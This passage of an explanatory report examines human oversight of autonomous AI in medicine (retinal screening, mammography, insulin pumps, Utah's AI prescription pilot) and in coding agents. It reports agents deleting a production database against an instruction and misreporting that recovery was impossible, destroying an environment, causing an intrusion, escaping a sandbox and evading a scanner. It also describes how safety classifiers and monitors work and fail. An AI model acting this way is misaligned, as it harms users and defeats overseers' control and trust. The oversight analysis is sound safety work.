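*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that a second system, EyeArt, received clearance in 2020, and that the manufacturer of IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore) claims to have installed its system in more than 1,000 clinics. The manufacturer has also developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. In 2023 it funded a new study of this version at eight primary care sites, with advice from the FDA on the design (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous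 AI system*). Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the company that makes another system, AEYE-DS, report three trials of it in more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

Removing the doctor also removes a source of feedback, as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out. Specialists see the patients whom the software refers, so they can discover its false alarms. Nobody re-examines the patients it clears, so the 30 missed cases might be found only at the next test or when someone's sight deteriorates. A manufacturer could find them sooner by having specialists grade a random sample of negative results. Autonomous screening can still greatly improve access. The same review describes a trial in which an autonomous system raised screening completion among young people with diabetes to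 100%.

### One radiologist or two

In traditional breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram, but radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans needed a second reader. At least one radiologist still read every scan. According to Lund University, the software gave each scan a risk score that determined whether a second radiologist read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

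The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard double reading. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more detected cancers. The workload reduction implies that about 12 scans in 100 went to two readers. Double reading takes 200 readings per 100 scans, while reading 88 scans once and the other 12 twice takes 112, which is 44% fewer.

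Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to cause harm. The trial therefore continued until it could count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results. The figures below come from two summaries, HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) and epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*.

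| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the first row as a 12% reduction. With about 53,000 women in each group, it amounts to roughly 82 cases against 93, a gap that chance could easily produce. The trial set out to show that AI support was not worse than double reading, and it did.

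The rise in sensitivity is also less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, and some of these may have been harmless. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Based on the published rates, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. However, the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the invasive, larger and more aggressive kinds, which is consistent with the extra detections being useful.

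MASAI counted the cancers that radiologists missed while using the software, so its results include any errors like those in Dratsch's experiment, where wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists. This makes the trial stronger evidence for radiologists using the software than a test of the software alone would be. A hospital that let the software clear low-risk scans without a radiologist would need another trial, because MASAI did not test that arrangement.

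### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. An automated insulin delivery system does part of this work. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. A controller predicts future glucose levels and sets a pump to deliver more insulin, less, or none. It adjusts the pump again as later readings reflect the change.

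The patient operates this loop. In most systems, the patient must still enter meals and respond to alarms. A clinician helps choose the settings beforehand and reviews the records at appointments, but does not monitor doses as they are delivered. Lenz points out in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* that the patient's body is also part of the control system, and the reduced role of clinicians creates new kinds of risk.

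Too much insulin can make a person confused or unconscious. The pump cannot take back insulin it has delivered, and that insulin keeps working for hours. The sensor adds a delay because it measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose. If blood glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute and the sensor is 10 minutes behind, blood glucose is already 60 when an alarm sounds at a reading of 70. Six minutes later it reaches 54, which doctors regard as seriously low, and sugar may take about 15 minutes to work. The controller therefore has to cut the insulin based on predicted glucose, well before the alarm sounds.

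A patient may sleep through an alarm at night, so some systems also send it to a partner's or parent's phone, much as a ship's alarm passes to other engineers. The automatic cut in insulin protects the patient while people wake up.

An insulin pump can safely be turned off only for a short time. Pumps normally carry only fast-acting insulin, and without it a patient can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours. If the sensor drops out, the system therefore needs to keep delivering some insulin. Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, returns to the patient's preset rate after about 20 minutes without readings. In the terms used for car steering, this is fail-degraded. The patient still gets insulin, but the pump no longer reacts if glucose falls, so it must alert the patient that automatic control has stopped.

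A wrong sensor reading is harder to handle than a missing one. Lying on the sensor in bed can make it read too low, and the controller then withholds insulin needlessly. A falsely high reading is more dangerous because it can lead the controller to give an overdose. A maximum dose that applies regardless of the reading limits the harm, as an automatic trading limit does for a faulty algorithm.

The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 governs how manufacturers develop devices that use a measurement of the patient's body to control treatment. The manufacturer must specify how the control loop should respond to disturbances and to differences between patients, limit the controller's output, provide alarms and a fallback mode, and test the complete system. The standard does not set a glucose target.

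The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives non-binding recommendations on design, laboratory and animal testing, and labelling. According to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, the final version added more examples of devices and risks, partly at manufacturers' request. For insulin controllers, the FDA has since 2008 accepted a computer simulation of people with diabetes in place of animal tests, but it still expects clinical evidence. In 2016 it approved the first system that automatically raised and lowered background insulin, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. Medtronic had tested the system on just over 120 people for three months, without a control group.

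### Utah's staged withdrawal of review

Utah is testing whether doctors can gradually stop checking an AI system that renews prescriptions. A state office can suspend particular rules to let companies try out AI products under supervision. It agreed to do this for Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025 and announced the agreement in January 2026. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

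A patient first proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label or bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, changes in health and overdue laboratory tests. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it must pass the request to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists know that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician.

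The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, withdraws human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
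| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The signed agreement specifies 250 patients in total and a review of every case in phase 2, but two news reports differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be a much larger test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that phase 2 will sample 10% of cases.

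In phase 1, the physician is in the loop. In phase 2, a physician who reviews the case within hours may still reach the patient before they take the medicine. In phase 3, sampling mainly measures how often the system makes mistakes. If it makes 10 serious mistakes in 10,000 renewals and physicians review 5% of the renewals, the sample has only about a 40% chance of including at least one.

The system may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Doctronic also left out injectable medicines. The original list had about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives, heart medicines and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state later removed two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

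The pilot has moved more slowly than its early publicity suggested. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a physician still had to approve every renewal.

### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, such as a laboratory result. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and thought the other 31% were overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

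Out of 100 requests, physicians accepted about 66 renewals as they stood and questioned 6 or 7. They also thought about 9 patients had not needed a referral. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. This would spare some patients a wait, but loosening the criterion without other changes would also let more unsafe renewals through. The state says it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

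A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. This figure favours the AI because the second opinion could only raise the approval rate. If a second physician had also reviewed the cases that the first approved, and had independently questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83%. According to the state's slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is more useful, but agreement between physicians does not show that either is right. Utah's results rest on the judgement of physicians working for Doctronic, without a separate reference standard like the one in the IDx-DR trial. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

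About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is reassuring about the AI and the physicians together, but it reveals little about the AI alone, since the physicians could stop its mistakes. Disagreements between the AI and the physicians are more informative. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

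The number of patients is also small. If a system has a chance *p* of seriously harming each patient, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 250 patients, this falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 1.2%. Seeing no serious harm in phase 1 would therefore be compatible with a true rate of 1 in 85 patients. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 patients with no serious harm.

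The agreement names the measures Doctronic must report in each phase, such as how often it agrees with physicians, but does not give the values it must reach. The state says the company must show consistent safety before it moves to phase 2. IDx-DR's developers had to meet targets they had set before seeing the results, which makes a disappointing number harder to explain away.

### The doctors' objections and the case for access

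In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment may spend years on an outdated treatment. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes for a renewal and mentions a headache or rash, which somebody has to judge as a possible effect of the medicine.

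The state refused to suspend the pilot, pointing out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that other medical professionals had examined the plan. This is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about phases 2 and 3, when renewals will no longer require a physician's prior approval.

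The American College of Physicians (2026) focused on those phases. It argued that agreement rates do not establish safety, and that evaluators should look for missed problems, medication errors and unequal effects on different groups of patients. It also warned of automation bias among the reviewers. If physicians grow used to accepting the AI's recommendations, the agreement rate will rise even if the AI has not improved, and the people running the pilot could then mistake the physicians' complacency for evidence that their review is no longer needed. Seeded errors would help detect this.

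Another dispute concerns what information the system has. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to records from patients' usual doctors. Without those records, a patient whose kidney function has declined might answer every question honestly and still get a renewal at the wrong dose. The memorandum compares the benefits of access with the information doctors ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. That is the right comparison because, according to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The state later told the board that it had improved the requirements for records and continuity of care.

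The argument for the pilot is that many patients cannot easily reach a doctor. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to have retired by 2035. A careful review process that takes three weeks can also put patients at risk if they run out of blood pressure medicine while waiting for an appointment.

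In its three-month update on the pilot, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, support in several languages and more thorough questioning. The system also saves physicians relatively little work during phase 1, because a physician still has to check each renewal.

Utah has responded to some of the objections in its newer pilots. Nolla Health's app, which began in October 2026, can prescribe eight topical acne treatments. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions in a similar way to Doctronic.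 HealthDay reports that August AI needs the regulators' written approval before it reduces human review.

### Why a more capable system may get less freedom

Doctronic's AI can discuss almost any symptom, but it still needs approval to renew a prescription for blood pressure tablets. In the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. IDx-DR, which detects only diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, may give its result without a doctor.

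Part of the reason is that a narrow system is easier to test. IDx-DR is used for one question with two possible results, so 900 people were enough to measure its accuracy reasonably well. Doctronic's 250 patients, spread over about 190 drugs, come to fewer than two per drug if each renews only one, so the trial could hardly reveal a problem with a particular medicine. The same number of patients would reveal far more if the trial started with ten drugs and added others as evidence accumulated.

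The checks that follow an AI's decision also matter. When IDx-DR refers someone, a specialist examines the eye before treating it, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. When Doctronic's system approves a prescription renewal without prior review, the next person to see it is a pharmacist, who may know little about the patient's recent health. The system's referrals to physicians protect only patients whose cases it flags as difficult.

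Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. A patient can stop using an acne cream that irritates the skin. But wrongly continuing a blood thinner can cause a serious bleed, and wrongly refusing one can leave the patient at risk of a stroke, so refusal is not a safe fallback. Even IDx-DR's false negatives can lead to lasting damage, so the instruction to repeat the test after 12 months is important.

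Liability gives a manufacturer a reason to stay within these limits. IDx-DR's maker accepts contractual liability for the software's readings, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. Utah's agreement preserves injured patients' right to sue Doctronic, but the state's licensing division promises not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorised. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget. She also warned that changes a company makes to its product after approval might receive less scrutiny than the original product did. The state has since revised the terms to clarify liability and lists Mello among its advisers.

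Insulin pumps do not fit this pattern neatly, because they give a potentially lethal drug that nobody can withdraw once it is delivered. They run without a clinician because no clinician could adjust a dose every five minutes, day and night. The realistic alternative is for patients to adjust the doses by hand, which they cannot do while asleep.

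## AI agents that write and run software

AI coding agents edit program files, run commands and sometimes change systems that customers are using. Software developers leave them running overnight mostly for convenience, since the work could usually wait until morning, whereas an insulin pump adjusts doses at night because its user has to sleep. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used coding agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, although the second survey was smaller.

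### Working beside an agent or leaving it alone

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when necessary. They usually did so because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. The sample was not representative, and developers' accounts of their own behavior may be inaccurate.

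Common errors take minutes to develop, so a developer who is watching has time to interrupt. But a command that deletes a database table can finish in a second, too fast for even an attentive developer to stop, so the safeguard has to act before the command runs.

An agent that runs overnight has nobody to answer its questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains the practical problem: if every file change and command needs approval, the user can't start a large task and walk away. (Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Claude Code is its coding agent.)

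An agent working unattended overnight is not necessarily more dangerous than a supervised one. If it works on a separate copy of the code, its mistakes do no harm until somebody adopts the changes, which a developer can review in the morning. An agent working inside a live service can harm customers immediately, even when its user is present.

### One database change, four set-ups

Suppose an online shop stores each customer's address as one block of text, and a developer asks an agent to split it into columns for street, city and postcode. The agent writes a script that adds the new columns, copies the addresses across and deletes the old column. The script works on a small test copy but garbles most foreign addresses. It then has to run on the production database, which the live shop uses.

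The shop makes a backup at 2 a.m. If the script runs at 3 and someone discovers the damage at 9, restoring the whole backup would erase seven hours of orders. The developer would instead have to extract the old addresses from the backup and merge them with the live data. The shop could not recall parcels already on their way to the wrong address.

| Set-up | Who can notice the error | When | What the developer can still undo |
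|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every action | The developer, if they read the script | Before it runs | Everything, if they refuse; otherwise only what the backup holds |
| Approval for risky actions | The developer, at the production step | Before it runs | The same; earlier steps changed only files and the test copy |
| Automated screening | A classifier, if the action goes beyond the request; otherwise the developer or a customer | Before it runs, or hours later | Everything, if the classifier blocks it; otherwise only what the backup holds |
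| Unattended, with permissions that forbid deletion | Automatic tests, or the developer in the morning | After the copying | Nearly everything, because the old column is still there |

### Approval for every action

An approval prompt puts the developer in the loop, because the action doesn't happen until they agree. Claude Code worked like this by default until August 2026. In the example, a prompt would appear before the script ran, so the developer could read the script and notice that it assumes domestic postcodes.

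Approval prompts may not help users much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts show a command but not its effect on files, so a short command that runs a script looks routine whatever the script contains.

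Users approve 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure proves that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who looked only for danger would approve 99.9% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which is more telling because it suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command.

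Anthropic also measured attention directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a harmless prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They refused the command 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

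The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the hit rate at work may be higher. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case time does not explain the whole fall. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since agents that stop less often get more use. Even so, a hit rate of 13.6% is far below any in Mackworth's experiments, and better motivation seems unlikely to close the whole gap.

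Developers who review their agents' code carefully are not necessarily careful about approving the agents' actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 developers said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of these, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it.

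*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* attributes such habits to the design of the job. The user has their own goal and must also judge each step as an expert, keep track of the plan and foresee consequences. The paper recommends deliberate pauses at important decisions, displays that help people regain an overview, and staff rotation. It also warns of a feedback loop in which developers train later models on the responses of people who have stopped paying attention. It is a position paper and does not test its remedies.

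*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests a smaller change, which is for the prompt to show whether the user can reverse the action. For the address script, the user would probably pay more attention to a line stating that the old column will exist only in last night's backup than to a file name.

### Approval for risky actions

An agent can write a script and run it freely on a test copy, then ask the developer before it touches production. A developer who sees one prompt instead of 100 should have more attention for it. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

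Someone has to define which actions are risky, and users tend to define them too narrowly or not at all. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allow any program written in a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything, including the address script.

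Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise an agent better with rules based on consequences. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one by one, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

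The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that had to approve every action, and about 14 points less than the automated reviewer. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions while the agent was running. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 at the prompt.

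Fewer prompts did not make people more careful, at least over 18 actions. Because the study compared whole designs, it can't show which feature made the difference. For a production database, though, the results suggest using "never" for any action the developer already knows they would refuse, such as deleting a column at night, because they gain nothing from being asked.

### Automated screening

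In August 2026, Anthropic began making automated screening, which it calls auto mode, the default in Claude Code. By November, interactive sessions started in this mode on every plan, while non-interactive runs started in manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's engineering account describes how the screening works:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can reverse.
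2. A fast filter checks every other action and is deliberately quick to object.
3. If the filter objects, a language model reasons about the case and decides whether to block the action.
4. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over. If there is no user, the run ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It checks whether the user authorised the action. If the developer had asked only for new columns, the classifier should block the deletion of the old one. If the developer had also asked for the deletion, the classifier would probably let the script run despite the garbled addresses, because they are a problem with the quality of the work rather than with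 authorisation.

On Anthropic's test data, the fast filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

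Screening still did much better than people in the experiment with planted commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total to just 943. The testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people as well.

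The same pattern appeared in real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is less certain because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Like a bank's AI monitor, a classifier may make the same mistakes as the agent if the two models are related. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses the risk as

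*share of actions with an error that escapes = error rate × miss rate + covariance,*

where the covariance is positive if the checker tends to fail on the same cases as the agent. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of actions and its checker misses 10% of dangerous mistakes in general. If the two are independent, 1 action in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If they share training data and the checker misses half of this particular agent's mistakes, it is 5 in 1,000. Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often a checker misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses errors from elsewhere. He also recommends checks of a different kind, such as fixed analysis tools. In the example, a simple count of rows with an empty postcode would catch the garbled addresses without any language model.

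Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. According to its figures, that review is weak when it follows dozens of other prompts in the same afternoon, so developers need to treat it as a separate task.

### Unattended running inside fixed permissions

In the last set-up, the developer gives the agent a database account that can add and fill columns but cannot delete anything, then goes home. The script copies the addresses, garbles the foreign ones and stops with an error when it tries to delete the old column. Nobody notices until morning, but the shop is still reading the old column, so no customer is affected. The developer corrects the script and runs it again.

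Permissions work even when no one is watching the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes a common version, Claude Code's sandbox, which limits network access and lets the agent write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders.

Written instructions are much weaker than built-in controls. Developers often keep a file of rules for their agents, such as "never commit secrets". *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares such rules with the controls built into Claude Code. By an automated estimate, 16.6% of the rules had a matching control, and human checkers judged even that figure too high. A permission can block a command or a folder, but it usually can't enforce a rule that depends on meaning, such as a ban on putting passwords in code. For those rules, the developer relies on the agent to follow instructions.

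Fixed permissions also have to be set correctly, because they limit what an agent's mistakes can affect. If a company gives its agent a developer's own account, the agent has the same permissions as the developer.

### What users do as they gain experience

The best evidence on how people divide their attention between these set-ups is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, before screening became the default. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions, including complete sessions from Claude Code and 998,481 separate actions from thousands of customers' systems that used its public API. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented staff from reading it.

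| Measure in Claude Code | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between receiving the user's message and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

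Anthropic concludes that experienced users now oversee agents by watching and intervening rather than approving each step. It therefore argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this requirement would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favorably, noting that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

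The reasons for interrupting support the sceptics' view. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or excessive (17%). These users were steering the work, which is useful but doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous command. In a session with automatic approval, they could hardly catch one, because it would run before they had read it. The comparison also doesn't separate learning from selection, because people who dislike working with agents may give up long before their 750th session.

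On the public interface, about 80% of actions came from agents with some safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Anthropic treats the second figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions overnight would take about four irreversible ones.

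Wu and colleagues found that the type of work explained only 2.1% of the variation in how much autonomy developers reported giving their agents, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Ideally, people would grant more autonomy where mistakes matter less. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and did not use more safeguards to compensate.

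### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. According to his public posts at the time, the agent then deleted the production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

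Lemkin was working with the agent when it deleted the data, but he learned of the deletion only afterwards. The freeze was an instruction that nothing in the system enforced. The agent also wrongly reported that he could not restore the data, but the rollback function worked when he tried it. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data, so information about what can still be undone should come from the database rather than from the agent that damaged it.

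Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. With separate databases, the same mistake would have destroyed only a test copy. The company also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

The second case is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, in December 2025. According to several anonymous employees cited in Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro was working autonomously when it encountered a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, Kiro normally needs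 two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

Amazon denied that AI caused the outage. In *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, a spokesperson told CRN that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". Amazon added that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, that no customer had enquired about the interruption, and that a second outage described in the report had never happened. The outage affected only one service, a tool for analysing costs, in one of 39 regions. In March, Amazon also disputed reports that AI-written code had caused failures in its online shop. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that their use was not the cause.

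In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) thought the two rebuttals had moved from informing to "coping". The dispute over blame matters less for oversight because both accounts identify the permissions as a point of failure. If the employees are right, an agent made a drastic choice that an engineer would probably have questioned, and a permission error allowed the agent to carry it out. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to production, applies to both people and agents.

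The interruption was minor for most customers, but a 13-hour outage would use up almost 15 years of the downtime allowed under a 99.99% uptime promise.

### Nine days to trace an intrusion

Lemkin found out quickly because the data was his. When an agent harms somebody else, its owner may learn of it only after others do. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suffered an intrusion between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, later acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it had traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended. By then, no approval or stop button at OpenAI could have limited the harm, so its staff could only review what had happened.

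On the same day, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a different problem in a model built to work by itself for very long periods. The company had released the model to a limited group of its own staff. When the model met a restriction, it kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped. In one case its instructions were to post results only to an internal channel, but after about an hour it found a weakness in its sandbox and published them on a public site. In another, it deliberately worked around a scanner that had blocked it, and its messages to the user openly described what it was doing.

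OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access. It then made several changes before it restored access for a limited group:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.
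- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

Approval prompts and single-action screening can both miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce something nobody would approve. Monitoring the sequence addresses this weakness. In the database example, copying the customer table to a test folder and sharing a test folder with a contractor are both routine, but together they can give the contractor customer data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) similarly proposes giving human reviewers a prompt that links the current request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequence.

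OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the remaining misses low in severity, but gave no rates. One was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it did no damage because it timed out. This was a near miss, and a company that grades such events by their outcome will underestimate its risk.

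OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. This is reassuring only to the extent that the company would notice one quickly, and it had recently taken nine days to notice the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published some of the most specific government guidance on agents, the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deploying it, and to make named people accountable. It also covers technical controls throughout the agent's life and the responsibilities of users. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that approval still works. Financial regulators have since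 asked banks to require human approval at similar points.

In May 2026, Singapore hosted a scientific meeting that led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting research agenda, including staff of the leading AI companies. Several principles bear directly on the cases above:

| Principle | Meaning | Where it was missing |
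|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its task needs | Replit, and AWS on either account |
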